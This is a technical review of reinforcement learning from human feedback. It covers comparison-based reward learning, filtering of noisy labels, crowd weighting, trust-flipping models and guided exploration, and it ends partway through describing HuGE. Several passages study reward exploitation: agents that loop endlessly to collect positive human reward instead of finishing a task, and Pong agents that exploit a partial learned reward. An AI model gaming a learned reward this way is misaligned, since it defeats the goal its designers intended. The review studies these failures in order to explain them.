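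Suppose a move adds one hole, the agent predicted a signal of 0, and the trainer gives −1. With a step size α of 0.1, the weight on holes falls by 0.1, so the agent now predicts less approval for moves that add holes. When the trainer gives no signal, the agent does not adjust its weights, so it does not treat silence as a score of zero.

The agent then chose the move with the highest predicted signal and ignored any signals that might follow later moves, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. Knox and Stone reasoned that a trainer who approves of a move has already considered where it leads. They also wanted recent feedback to count more, because trainers raise their standards as the agent improves.

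Nine people, four of whom had no computer science background, trained agents. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines per game on average. The fastest self-taught program in the comparison needed 120 games to reach 50. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought the agent could not improve further. The best self-taught program, however, cleared about 586,000 lines per game after 3,000 games. Knox and Stone suspect that the learning rule or the simple linear model limited the human-trained agents. The experiment therefore shows that people can get an agent started quickly, but it provides little evidence of how far their feedback could take a better learner.

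### The comparison loop

Nobody can score every action of an agent that needs thousands of hours of practice. Christiano and colleagues asked people about less than 1% of the agent's experience and trained a neural network to fill in the rest. Their method is a loop:

1. **Collect clips.** The policy acts in the simulated environment, starting with random behaviour, and the system cuts short clips from the recording.
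2. **Ask for comparisons.** Three reward networks, each fitted to a different random sample of the answers so far, predict which clip in a pair people will prefer. Out of ten candidate pairs, the system shows people the one on which the networks disagree most. A person can choose either clip, call a tie, or answer "can't tell", in which case the system discards the pair.
3. **Fit the reward.** The system fits the networks to the answers with the Bradley-Terry model, counting a tie as half a vote for each clip. It then rescales the three outputs and averages them.
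4. **Train the policy.** A standard reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy to earn more of the predicted reward.
5. **Repeat.** The changed policy produces new kinds of behaviour, and people compare clips of those.

In practice the steps run in parallel. Questions come quickly at first and then less often. In the robot tasks, people answered a quarter of them before the policy had learned anything. Choosing pairs by disagreement was a crude rule, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing them at random. Developers later used much the same loop to train language models, with pieces of text in place of clips.

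### Contractors, synthetic labels and the true reward

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. They compared agents trained on human answers with agents trained on synthetic labels or directly on the true reward programmed into the task.

On the robot tasks, training with 700 synthetic labels nearly matched training with the true reward, and training with 1,400 did slightly better. The paper suggests that the learned reward gave better guidance because it also credited behaviour that usually comes before success. Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as efficient as synthetic labels to equally efficient.

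The Atari games were harder. Agents trained on synthetic labels matched or came close to those trained on the true reward on Beam Rider and Pong, but never matched them on Space Invaders or Breakout. With 5,500 answers per game, human answers usually worked about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse. The exception was Q*bert, where training on human answers failed but an agent trained on synthetic labels eventually came close to one trained on the true reward.

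Training on human answers worked better in two cases. In Ant, where a simulated four-legged robot has to move to the right, the agent trained on human answers clearly outperformed those trained on synthetic labels. The human judges preferred clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be useful guidance. The programmed reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less. In the racing game Enduro, an agent exploring at random rarely passes another car, so it rarely scores. People rewarded any progress towards passing, and the agent trained on their answers beat the one trained on the game's score.

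The contractors deserve only part of the credit for the Ant result, because the researchers had told them to prefer an upright robot. The instructions ranked the criteria for each task. For Ant, standing upright came first, then the height of the body if neither robot was upright, and speed to the right broke ties. Atari contractors had to play each game for five minutes and received a list of good and bad events. In effect, the contractors applied a reward function that an expert had written in words. Writing such a list is much easier than writing a formula. But the experiment tested only whether untrained people can apply a standard they are given, so we don't know whether they could have come up with a good one themselves.

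The comparison with synthetic labels is also rough. Each human result comes from a single training run, while the other results are averages of three or five. One researcher gave the feedback on two of the robot tasks because time was short. The researchers also gave all the feedback for the new behaviours, including the backflips that a one-legged robot learned from 900 comparisons in under an hour.

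### How errors reach the policy

Suppose people have consistently favoured a gripper on the hinge side of the kitchen cabinet. The learned reward per step is 2 at the hinge, 0 at the next two positions on the way to the goal, and 3 at the goal. The hinge is a false peak, because the agent has to give up reward to leave it. A designer who checks only that the reward is highest at the goal may miss this problem.

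Staying at the hinge forever earns 2 / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. An agent that leaves earns nothing for two steps and then 3 on every later step, which is worth 3γ² / (1 − γ). If the episode ends at the goal, the agent receives the 3 only once, so leaving is worth 3γ².

| | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the false peak | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| Leave, and keep earning at the goal | 9.6 | 24.3 | 294 |
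| Leave, and the episode ends at the goal | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

If the agent keeps earning at the goal, then at a discount factor (γ) of 0.8, staying at the hinge earns 10 and leaving earns 9.6, so even a perfect optimiser stays. Leaving is better once γ exceeds about 0.82. At 0.9 the agent should leave (24.3 against 20), but an agent that has never seen the goal may not, because everything it has found away from the hinge is worth 0. If it tries a random move on one step in ten, and half of those moves lead towards the goal, its chance of making three random moves towards the goal in a row is 1 in 8,000. If people had liked the hinge enough to push its score above 3, leaving would not be worthwhile at any discount factor.

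Asking for more comparisons may not help much. Once the gripper hovers at the hinge, most new clips show it there, so people rarely have anything better to choose. If they still think hovering there is good, their answers will confirm its score. For this reason, HuGE, which Torne and colleagues tested against a learned reward, keeps people's answers out of the agent's objective.

When the episode ends at the goal, the agent maximizes the learned reward by never finishing, and raising the discount factor makes this problem worse. Knox and Stone found the same problem with real trainers in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. Of 46 people who trained agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill, 45 gave more positive reward than negative. If an agent can collect net positive reward each time it circles, it can earn more by circling than by finishing.

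Knox and Stone tested this with reward models fitted to the scores of 19 trainers on the car task. They trained new agents on each model with a range of discount factors. All 19 agents trained at a discount factor of 1 failed to reach the top within 400 steps, the worst possible result, as did 18 of the 19 trained at 0.99. The researchers watched five of the agents trained at 1, and all five drove in repetitive loops. With every trainer's model, the agent trained at 1 collected more predicted approval per episode than the one trained at 0. The trainers had originally taught agents that maximized only immediate reward, and they might have given different scores to agents that also optimized for future reward.

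This problem helps explain why earlier systems that learned from human reward used unusually low discount factors, such as 0.7 for Cobot and 0 for TAMER. But a low discount factor also makes it harder to leave a false peak for a reward a few steps away. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) let the task continue after the agent reached the goal instead of ending the episode. In simple tasks, this reduced the problem and let agents learn from people while planning ahead. The problem returned when the agents updated their estimates mainly for situations close to their current one, a restriction Knox and Stone introduced in anticipation of more complex tasks.

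Comparisons have a related weakness. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the differences between scores, so the answers fit equally well if every score is a point higher. That extra point would reward the agent for each step it delays the end of the episode. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned reward to an average of zero. They removed early endings from all their tasks because an ending gives away information about the task. Removing them also makes an added constant harmless, since every policy then collects it for the same number of steps.

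A learned reward can go wrong even when every answer is correct. In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all of their synthetic labels before training started. Some of the resulting Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same volley endlessly. The early clips came from an agent that played very differently, so the labels captured only part of the true reward.

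*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) studies such failures across several benchmark tasks. The learned rewards predicted new comparisons almost without error but still produced poor policies. Training pushed the agents into situations unlike those in the comparisons. In these situations, the learned reward was high but the true reward was low. Wrong answers, irrelevant features and missing information about the state all made the problem worse. Testing a learned reward on held-out answers is therefore a weak safeguard, because those answers cover few of the situations that the agent will later seek out.

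### Turning unsteady scores into comparisons

Scores are harder to give consistently than comparisons, but a person can give them continuously while the agent acts. For *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 adults who knew nothing about the algorithms or the tasks, and paid them $20 a session. Each person watched agents learn three games: bowling, finding treasure in a maze, and hide-and-seek. They rated the agents' behavior by moving a mouse over a window, which gave a continuous score from −1 to 1.

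GUIDE shifts each score back by one or two seconds to allow for reaction time, then adds it to the game's own reward. In the treasure maze, for example, the game gives 10 points for the treasure and takes away 1 for each step. The agent therefore still earns points for success even if a person misjudges its behavior. A neural network learns to predict each person's scores so that training can continue after the person leaves.

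With ten minutes of human feedback, the success rate was up to 30% higher than with the same learning algorithm alone. Before the experiment, participants took six short tests of skills such as reaction speed and mental rotation, and the 15 people with the best results trained better agents than the group as a whole. Zhang and colleagues call the correlation between test results and agent performance significant, but they report it as 7.522. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so the strength of the link is unclear.

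Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, used the recordings of these 50 people to build a better stand-in for the absent trainer. They noticed that people often gave very different scores to nearly identical behaviour at different times in a session. They attribute this to rising expectations, so that wandering around the maze looks promising at first and aimless later. Plain inconsistency could also explain the plots they present, and either would make the raw scores harder for a network to predict.

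Ji and Chen compare only scores that a person gave within a few seconds of each other. They take a window of ten consecutive scores, covering about five seconds, and form all 45 possible pairs. The behaviour with the higher score wins, unless the scores differ by less than 5% of the scale, in which case the pair counts as a tie. On a scale from −1 to 1, scores of 0.62 and 0.55 tie, while 0.62 beats 0.30. They then move the window along by one score and repeat the process. They use the Bradley-Terry model to fit a separate reward model to each person's pairs. Removing either the short window or the tie rule made the agents perform worse.

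In a second version, Pref-GUIDE Voting, each of the 50 reward models votes on every pair, including pairs from sessions its own trainer never saw. If 35 models vote for clip A, 10 for clip B and 5 for a tie, the label is (35 + 2.5) / 50 = 0.75 in favour of A. A final reward model learns from these graded labels.

With feedback from the 15 people who had done best on the tests, Ji and Chen's individual reward models beat GUIDE on all three games. With feedback from all 50, they fell slightly below GUIDE on the treasure game, so converting scores into comparisons did not fully protect the agents from poor feedback. The voting version beat both GUIDE and the individual models in every condition, and it did about as well with all 50 people as with the top 15. Ji and Chen also fitted one model to everyone's pairs, which did better than voting on bowling but worse on the other two games.

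In the treasure and hide-and-seek games, the voting version also outperformed an expert's dense reward, which gave the agent credit for exploring until the target came into view and then for getting closer. Zhang and colleagues had treated this reward as an upper limit on what human feedback could achieve. It was not, though a different or better-tuned expert reward might have scored higher.

The 15 people with the lowest test scores contributed 29% to 30% of the winning votes, almost exactly their share of the group. Their models therefore seem to have agreed with the majority about as often as anyone else's. This is consistent with weak trainers making scattered errors, which a vote can outweigh, rather than shared errors.

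## Can errors be filtered or averaged out?

A reward learned from human feedback reflects wrong answers as well as right ones, so designers have looked for ways to remove the wrong ones before training. They can check each answer against the rest of the data and discard or reverse the suspicious ones. They can also ask several people the same question and combine their answers. How well either approach works depends mostly on whether the errors are random or systematic.

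### Simulated teachers

Researchers usually test these repairs on simulated people. Many of the simulations come from the *B-Pref* benchmark, which added flawed teachers to the usual synthetic labeller. Chhan and colleagues use its main formula, an extension of the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(βR_A) / (exp(βR_A) + exp(βR_B))

R_A is the total true reward of clip A over its steps, and β sets how reliably the teacher notices a difference. If A's total is one point higher than B's, the teacher picks the wrong clip about 48% of the time when β is 0.1, 27% of the time when β is 1, and almost never when β is 10.

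The formula can also make a teacher short-sighted by multiplying each step's reward by γⁿ, where n is the number of steps left in the clip after it. With γ at 0.98, the first step of a 50-step clip counts 37% as much as the last, so the teacher judges mainly by how the clip ends. Another setting, ε, adds accidental errors. *B-Pref* also has a teacher who calls two clips equal when their total rewards are close. According to Li and colleagues, the poor results in the benchmark's tests appeared at error rates as low as 10%.

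### Checking labels against the reward model

RIME, a method that Cheng, Xiong and colleagues published in 2024, uses the learned reward model to check the labels it trains on. It scores each label by how far it is from the model's prediction. When the label is a definite A or B, this score equals the Bradley-Terry training penalty, which rises as the model's predicted probability for that label falls. RIME keeps labels with low scores and reverses those with very high ones.

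*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts RIME to a fixed set of labels. It reverses a label if its score exceeds about 6.9, meaning the reward model assigned that label a probability below 1 in 1,000. It leaves out doubtful labels that score below that limit, and the standard for keeping labels gets stricter as training goes on.

The method relies on the fact that neural networks tend to fit the pattern shared by most labels before they fit the exceptions. An isolated misclick therefore gets a high score and stands out. But if most people wrongly prefer a gripper on the hinge side of the cabinet, the network learns that preference, so the wrong labels get low scores and the few correct ones get high scores, as if they were errors. RIME also has trouble when the network rates two clips almost equally, because either answer then gets a score of about 0.69 and the filter can't separate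 the wrong one from the right one.

TREND, by Huang, Levy and colleagues (2025), trains three reward models, each of which selects labels that are likely to be correct and passes them to the others. A single model that selects a wrong label keeps learning from it, but three separately trained models are less likely to select the same wrong label. Li and colleagues report that RIME performed well with up to 30% random error and TREND with up to 40%. However, TREND also needs demonstrations from someone who can perform the task, which many people who could answer comparisons can't do.

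### Errors that depend on the clips

Li and colleagues tested RIME on errors that occur in particular kinds of cases, using three simulated robots: the two-legged Walker, the running HalfCheetah and the four-legged Quadruped. A synthetic labeller judged every pair, and the researchers then reversed 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels. They averaged the results over five runs. They could not include TREND because its code was not public.

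Even when errors fell on pairs at random (uniform error), RIME's return on Walker dropped from 848 at 10% error to 633, 363 and finally 120 at 40%. The table shows how its returns at 30% error varied with which labels the researchers reversed.

| Which labels are wrong | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs (uniform error) | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Similar clips, by raw distance | 517 | 381 | 214 |
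| Similar clips, by a neural network's summary of them | 663 | 369 | 230 |
| Clips with very different joint torques | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Close calls for the learned reward | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Close calls and similar by raw distance | 369 | 295 | 156 |
| Close calls and similar by network summary | 267 | 433 | 150 |
| Close calls and very different torques | 338 | 403 | 130 |
| Errors chosen to get past RIME | 550 | 408 | 85 |

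Close calls are pairs whose totals are nearly equal under the current learned reward. In the three rows that combine two criteria, the researchers scored each pair on both and reversed the labels of the highest-scoring pairs. For the last row, they used the true answers to find the wrong labels that RIME would be least likely to flag as wrong.

Errors on close calls did the most damage on HalfCheetah, where the return was 182 instead of 473. At 40% error, the return was 2, compared with 309 under uniform error. But on Walker, they did less harm than uniform error at every rate except 40%, and even errors designed to get past RIME did less harm than random ones. In three further tasks with a robot arm, errors on close calls did more harm than uniform error in all 12 combinations of task and error rate.

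At a 10% error rate, the targeted errors led to a lower return than uniform error in 20 of 24 comparisons on the three walking and running tasks, but at 20% they did so in only 11. Returns also varied widely between runs. On Walker, the standard deviation under 30% uniform error was 177, so many of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

The test for close calls is harsher than real confusion because it mislabels every one of the closest pairs, while a person who can't tell two clips apart will guess and be right about half the time. When combining close calls with torque, the researchers also tried several weightings of the two criteria and reported what they call the optimum for each task and error rate, apparently meaning the most damaging one.

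### Is a filter better than no filter?

Li and colleagues ran the same tests with PEBBLE, RUNE and SURF, three methods that do no filtering. When 30% of the labels on HalfCheetah were wrong and the errors fell on close comparisons, PEBBLE scored 322 and RUNE 413, while RIME scored 182. SURF often did worst. It uses its own learned reward to label extra pairs, which the researchers think may multiply the teacher's errors.

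The paper reports that RIME was not the best of the four methods in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped, but the returns in its tables give 81%, 50% and 28%. Both sets of figures make RIME look worse than it is, because it counts as the best only when it beats all three other methods. Its average return was higher than PEBBLE's in 62 of 96 cases, including 28 of 32 on Quadruped but only 13 of 32 on HalfCheetah. A designer would not know in advance which of these tasks a new one resembles.

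The filter worked better when the researchers designed it for a known type of error. On Walker, they reversed the labels of similar clips, then had RIME ignore the pairs most likely to be wrong under that rule. This consistently beat ordinary RIME when the error rate was known. When they treated the rate as unknown and discarded the half of the pairs most likely to be wrong, the agent still did better at 30% and 40% error. The researchers acknowledge that knowing the type of error is a strict assumption. A designer who knew that people misjudge the hinge side could also just correct the instructions.

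### Vision-language models as labellers

Li and colleagues also replaced the simulated teacher with vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. They used the 7, 32 and 72 billion parameter versions of Qwen 2.5 VL. The model first described how two images differed with respect to the goal, then either chose the better one or answered that it was unsure. The researchers discarded pairs that received an unsure answer.

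In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. In Soccer, a robot arm pushes a ball into a goal. For comparison, the researchers trained agents on labels with the same rate of uniform error.

| | 7 billion | 32 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: wrong labels | 45.8% | 7.0% | 0.8% |
| Return with the model's labels | −201 | −158 | −46 |
| Return with uniform error | −2,237 | −22 | −23 |
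| Soccer: wrong labels | 46.3% | 35.6% | 29.6% |
| Return with the model's labels | 5 | 301 | 85 |
| Return with uniform error | 67 | 362 | 3 |

The smallest model mislabeled 45.8% of CartPole pairs, barely better than guessing, but its labels were far less harmful than uniform error at that rate. Most of its mistakes were on nearly identical images, such as one with the pole leaning slightly left and another with it leaning slightly right. The two positions are about equally good, so a wrong label hardly distorts the reward.

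For the two larger models, uniform error gave the better CartPole return instead. Each result comes from a single run, so they can't show whether the models' errors were really worse than uniform error. None of the agents solved Soccer. In one example the ball was already in the goal, but the model described it as out of view. Qwen 2.5 VL dates from early 2025, so these error rates are a poor guide to newer models.

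Errors on similar images were nearly harmless, while errors on close calls ruined results on HalfCheetah, probably because those calls were close only according to the learned reward. Early in training, the network may give two clips the same score because it has not yet learned what separates them. A wrong label then pushes it in the wrong direction where it has the most to learn. Methods that ask people about the pairs on which their reward networks disagree will tend to collect many such labels.

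### Majority votes

A designer can also leave individual answers alone and let a crowd outvote its own mistakes. Suppose 11 people judge a pair, and each is independently wrong with probability p. The majority is wrong if at least six of them are:

P(majority wrong) = Σ C(11, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 6 to 11

If 11 people judge independently and each is wrong 30% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 8% of the time. But if some cases mislead people so that each is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong on about 75% of those cases. Adding people makes this worse, and with 101 people the majority would be wrong on about 98% of them.

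Real data is probably closer to a mixture of the two. If misleading cases make up a fifth of all pairs, the average person is wrong 36% of the time, and a vote of 11 people reduces this to about 21%. However, about 70% of the remaining errors are on the misleading cases and are in the same direction. A filter like RIME is unlikely to catch them, because the wrong answer has become the usual one. These shared errors may also explain some of the mismatches in Metcalf and colleagues' crowd of 50.

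Researchers can also average over clips instead of people. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* splits the pairs into a pool of preferred clips and a pool of rejected ones. A neural network learns a numerical summary of each pool that distinguishes it from the other. The agent's reward is the similarity between its recent behaviour and the summary of the preferred pool. A few wrongly labelled clips change this summary very little. The paper reports stable returns with up to 20% of labels reversed at random, while some rival methods lost as much as 73% on particular datasets. With 40% reversed, every method got worse. But if most people preferred the hinge side, clips of the gripper at the hinge would fill the preferred pool.

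### Weighting people by how they agree

A majority vote gives careless and careful people equal weight. Chhan and colleagues' method, Crowd-PrefRL, estimates how reliable each person is without knowing any correct answers. It uses the Spectral Meta-Learner, a technique that Parisi, Strino and colleagues published in 2014.

An answer counts as +1 if it picks clip A and −1 if it picks clip B. A person's reliability is 1 − 2e, where e is their error rate, so it is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for someone who guesses, and −1 for someone who is always wrong. If people err independently and each clip is the right answer half the time, the covariance of two people's answers is the product of their reliabilities.

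Suppose Ana, Ben and Cy have error rates of 10%, 30% and 40%, so their reliabilities are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The covariance for each pair is the product of their reliabilities, which is 0.32 for Ana and Ben, 0.16 for Ana and Cy, and 0.08 for Ben and Cy. These three covariances are enough to calculate the reliabilities, apart from their sign. If the votes are weighted by reliability, Ana's 0.8 outweighs the other two's combined 0.6, so the combined answer is wrong 10% of the time. A simple majority would be wrong almost 17% of the time.

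For a larger crowd, the technique calculates the leading eigenvector of the covariance table. Each entry in the eigenvector approximates one person's relative reliability and serves as the weight on that person's answers. The technique then labels each pair with the sign of the weighted sum of the answers. The covariances can't determine the sign of the weights, because a crowd that is always right and a crowd that is always wrong show the same pattern of agreement. Chhan and colleagues therefore assume that most people are judging by the same true reward.

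The independence assumption matters more for non-experts. If several people share a mistake, their answers agree more often than their reliability justifies, so the calculation can give them extra weight. Each person also has the same weight on every pair, so someone who judges well in general but always prefers the hinge side keeps a high weight on the pairs they get wrong.

Chhan and colleagues tested the method on simulated people with different settings of the *B-Pref* formula. For the Walker task, they created 100 random crowds of 7 people, 100 of 11 and 100 of 15. Spectral weighting had a lower error rate than a majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, usually by no more than four percentage points. The advantage was greatest when some people were much more reliable than others. In nearly all crowds, the weighted labels were also more accurate than the best single person's.

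They then trained agents with two crowds of 15 on Walker, Quadruped and HalfCheetah. They chose one crowd because weighting beat the vote by about four points, and the other because weighting and the vote did about equally well. With the first crowd, agents trained on weighted labels earned higher returns than those trained on the vote on all three tasks, and came close to agents trained on perfect labels on Walker and Quadruped. With the second, the difference between weighting and the vote was small. They ran each method ten times but left out the two best and two worst runs, which makes the results look steadier than they were.

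The simulated crowds suited the method because each person's mistakes were drawn separately. Everyone also had to judge every pair, so a crowd of 15 needed 15 answers to produce one label. The study did not test whether collecting one answer for each of 15 different pairs would have helped the agent more.

### Trusting, ignoring or inverting a source

A person who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, provided the designer knows which is which. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, put this idea into the Bradley-Terry model by giving each source of feedback its own trust value, α:

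P(source prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(s_A − s_B)))

Suppose A's score is one point higher than B's. With an α of 1, the predicted chance that the source chooses A is about 73%, as in the ordinary model. With an α of 0, it is 50%, so the source's answers have no effect on the scores. With an α of −1, it is about 27%, so an answer of B counts as evidence for A. Training adjusts the scores and the trust values together. Each source can label different pairs, so the method avoids the main drawback of voting, which is that several sources must label the same pair.

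As with spectral weighting, the data alone can't determine the overall sign. Reversing the sign of every score and every trust value leaves all the predictions unchanged, but an agent trained on the reversed scores would learn the opposite of the task. Hosseini and colleagues start all scores at zero and all trust values equal, so the first update is roughly a majority vote, and later training builds on the result.

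In artificial tests with ten sources, this produced the correct sign about 99% of the time when reliable sources outnumbered those that were always opposed. When the opposed sources outnumbered the reliable ones, the method learned the reversed reward. Starting from large random scores instead reduced the success rate to about 57%, even with a reliable majority.

The researchers also trained agents with four simulated sources, one of which systematically reversed its answers. On a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, their method reached a success rate of about 85%, RIME reached roughly half that, and PEBBLE stayed near zero. The researchers point out that RIME was not designed for a source that is consistently wrong. When the fourth source guessed at random instead, every method learned the task and the gap narrowed.

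A consistently wrong source could be more useful than one that guessed. On Walker, with 500 comparisons from five sources, the return was 533 when two sources were reliable, two guessed and one was consistently wrong. When a third guesser replaced the consistently wrong source, the return fell to 263.

All the sources in these experiments were programs. Few human volunteers are likely to be wrong about everything, though someone could be if they misread which button meant "better". But the people who prefer the hinge side are right about most other pairs, so they would earn a positive trust value and their hinge answers would still count as correct. Hosseini and colleagues leave situation-dependent trust values to future work.

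### Modelling disagreement

Some of the answers these methods suppress may come from people who want something different. In a simulation by Chhan and colleagues, 11 of 15 people preferred a one-legged robot to run forward and four preferred it to jump high. Early in training, the spectral weights separated the two groups without any prior information that the groups existed. Once the agent had learned to do both, the groups no longer disagreed enough for the weights to separate them. With a crowd of 150, Chhan and colleagues also sorted people into groups by their weights and combined the answers within each group. The resulting labels were wrong about 1% of the time for the minority and never for the majority.

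People with different goals may still share some safety rules. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) looks for these shared rules and turns them into reusable behaviours for new tasks.

Yuan and colleagues studied real disagreement, using labels from 100 crowd workers for walking and maze tasks and from ten annotators for robot-arm tasks. Instead of one reward model, their method, PrefMoE, trains four that share some layers. For each clip, a small network sets how much each model contributes to the reward. The idea is that one might specialise in stability, for example, and another in forward progress.

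The researchers trained the agents on fixed recordings and scored them on the tasks' own measures. PrefMoE averaged 84.3 on the walking tasks, compared with 77.4 for a similar system with a single reward model. It also scored higher in the mazes, averaging 55.0 against 48.6, but the two systems were almost the same on the robot-arm tasks, with success rates of 74.6% and 73.4%.

With these human labels, the adapted version of RIME outperformed a simple reward model with no filter on the walking tasks, averaging 67.3 against 60.7, but not on the robot-arm tasks, where both scored about 62.5%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that on the robot-arm tasks the filter was discarding informative answers about ambiguous clips rather than mistakes.

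When a further 30% of the walking labels were reversed at random, PrefMoE kept 88% of its original score and the single model kept 74%. In another test, the number of annotators varied while the number of comparisons stayed fixed. PrefMoE and the single model did about equally well with ten annotators, and the gap between them grew as the pool expanded to 100. This widening gap is the best evidence that PrefMoE's advantage has to do with differences between people.

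However, the way PrefMoE combines its four reward models depends only on the clip, not on who answered. If two people give opposite answers about the same pair of clips, it still has to fit both answers with a single score for each clip. It can apply different standards to different kinds of behaviour, but it can't learn that one person wants the robot to run and another wants it to jump.

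## How can feedback steer exploration without becoming the reward?

Filters, votes and trust values all clean up people's answers before an agent learns to maximise them, but none reliably removes a mistake that most people share. In HuGE, people's answers affect only where the agent explores, so the agent has to use another source to learn how to reach the goal. Torne and colleagues built HuGE largely from earlier techniques that explore without human help. On their own, these techniques search either too little or too much.

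### Learning from missed goals

Suppose a hockey player shoots and the puck misses the net on the right. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learns only that the shot failed. *Hindsight Experience Replay* points out that the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so it shows how to get the puck to where it ended up. Hindsight relabelling applies this idea by treating a state the agent reached in a failed attempt as if it had been the goal.

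In the bit-flipping task, the algorithm replays each failed episode with the original target and again with the string the agent reached relabelled as the target. At least half of the replayed episodes therefore contain a success. In the experiment, the algorithm solved strings of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 bits with it.

That method still computes a reward for each relabelled goal and trains on it. *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (2019) presents a simpler method, goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL), which uses no reward. GCSL trains a policy by behaviour cloning, or copying demonstrated actions, but uses the agent's own relabelled paths as the demonstrations. If the gripper aims for the cabinet and ends up at the microwave, the policy learns to repeat those movements when its goal is the microwave. It does not learn that they were a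 bad way to reach the cabinet. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) calls this the central limitation of GCSL and adds the missing negative evidence to training.

Relabelling also teaches the agent only about places it has been. To get anywhere else, the agent has to generalise from those places, which often fails. In one task in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, a robot had to lift a box to a point in the air. The researchers could not train a successful policy until they recorded a single state with the box already in the gripper and started half the episodes from it. They later found that setting some goals on the table and some in the air also worked.

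Torne and colleagues tested an agent on a simulated floor of nine rooms, where it starts in the middle room and has to reach a room at the top. With GCSL, it learns to reach rooms at the bottom, but this generalises so badly that when its goal is the top room, it heads straight into a wall. It has never needed a detour in that direction, so it has no example to copy.

### Returning before exploring

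Another approach is to have the agent seek out unfamiliar states, often by giving it a bonus reward for reaching them. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga et al., 2019) suggests two reasons why such bonuses often don't work well.

They call the first problem detachment. An agent might start between two mazes, explore half of the western one, and then wander into the eastern one. When it finishes there, the path back to the unexplored half of the western maze is familiar and earns no bonus, so the agent has no reason to return and may have forgotten how.

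The second is derailment. Most agents explore by mixing random moves into everything they do, including returning to a promising state. If getting back takes 100 exact moves and the agent replaces 5% of its moves with random ones, it will arrive on only about 0.6% of attempts (0.95¹⁰⁰).

Go-Explore avoids detachment by keeping an archive of the states it has visited, with similar states grouped into cells. It avoids derailment by returning to a cell without any random moves and exploring only after it arrives. It adds any new cells to the archive, along with the paths that led to them. In a simulator, the quickest way to return is to restore a saved state. The resulting paths are fixed sequences of moves that might fail if anything changed, so a second phase uses the best ones as demonstrations to train a more reliable policy.

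*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) tested Go-Explore on a sparse-reward task in which a simulated robot arm had to put an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. PPO found no reward in a billion frames. An agent with a novelty bonus also found none, though it trained 50 times as long as Go-Explore's exploration phase. Go-Explore found successful paths to all four shelves, and the policies trained on those paths succeeded in 99% of trials. However, the researchers used their knowledge of the task to define the cells, and restoring a saved state is impossible with a physical robot.

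Go-Explore still needs a rule for choosing a cell. Its hand-written rules favour cells that it has rarely visited or that recently led to new ones, though every cell has some chance of being chosen. *Planning Goals for Exploration* (2023) notes that Go-Explore offers no general method for this choice. A rule based only on novelty spreads the search in every direction. On the nine-room floor, an agent that explores this way reaches the target room only after visiting all the others.

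A rough calculation shows how much human guidance could reduce exploration. In the simulated kitchen, the arm has 27 possible moves per step, not counting the gripper. Suppose that opening a door takes six exact moves, and that every sequence of moves leads to a different state. The agent then has about 387 million six-move sequences (27⁶) to search. If it explores two moves at a time, it has only 729 sequences to try at first, but if it treats all 729 end states as equally promising, it must continue from each of them and still faces all 387 million. If someone can point out the best end state after each round, the agent needs only three rounds of 729, or 2,187 sequences in all.

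### Letting a person pick the state

*Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues, 2019) has a person choose the agent's goals. In its method, DDL, the person sees the final states of several recent episodes and picks the one closest to the desired result. That state becomes the agent's goal until the next choice. Returning to a state the agent has already visited is useful because getting there quickly leaves more time to explore nearby.

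The agent also needs a way to measure its progress toward the chosen state. DDL measures distance as the number of time steps the policy takes to get from one state to another. A neural network learns these distances from the agent's own recordings. If the gripper was at the handle at step 20 and the door was open at step 35, the network learns to predict 15 for that pair. The reward at each step is the negative of the predicted distance to the chosen state.

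The network learns distances only from journeys that succeeded, so the agent can't simply move to whichever state has the lowest predicted distance. Suppose one route takes two steps but usually ends in a trap, and another takes three steps and always works. The risky route's learned distance is 2 however rarely it succeeds, so an agent minimising distance would always choose it. Hartikainen and colleagues instead have the agent minimise the sum of the predicted distances over the whole episode, which keeps growing if the agent is trapped far from the goal.

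In DDL's main test, a physical robot hand with nine joints learned to turn a valve by 180 degrees from camera images. The operator made ten choices during the first four hours of an eight-hour run, and the result was comparable to training on a hand-tuned reward that used the valve's true position. In simulated walking and running tasks, DDL used 100 synthetic choices and outperformed Christiano and colleagues' method with 750 comparisons on every task but one. However, each DDL choice was among five states, which gives more information than a comparison of two, and DDL used a more efficient learning algorithm.

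In DDL, the person's choice still determines the reward. If the operator mistakenly picks a state with the gripper at the hinge, the agent trains to reach the hinge until somebody picks another state. Each choice also applies to only one state, so the method learns nothing general about what people consider progress.

### The loop in HuGE

HuGE combines hindsight relabelling with Go-Explore's habit of returning before it explores, and uses people's comparisons to decide where to return. A neural network called the goal selector learns from the comparisons to estimate how far any state is from the goal. Training repeats the following steps:

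1. The goal selector chooses a state the agent has already visited, which Torne and colleagues call a breadcrumb.
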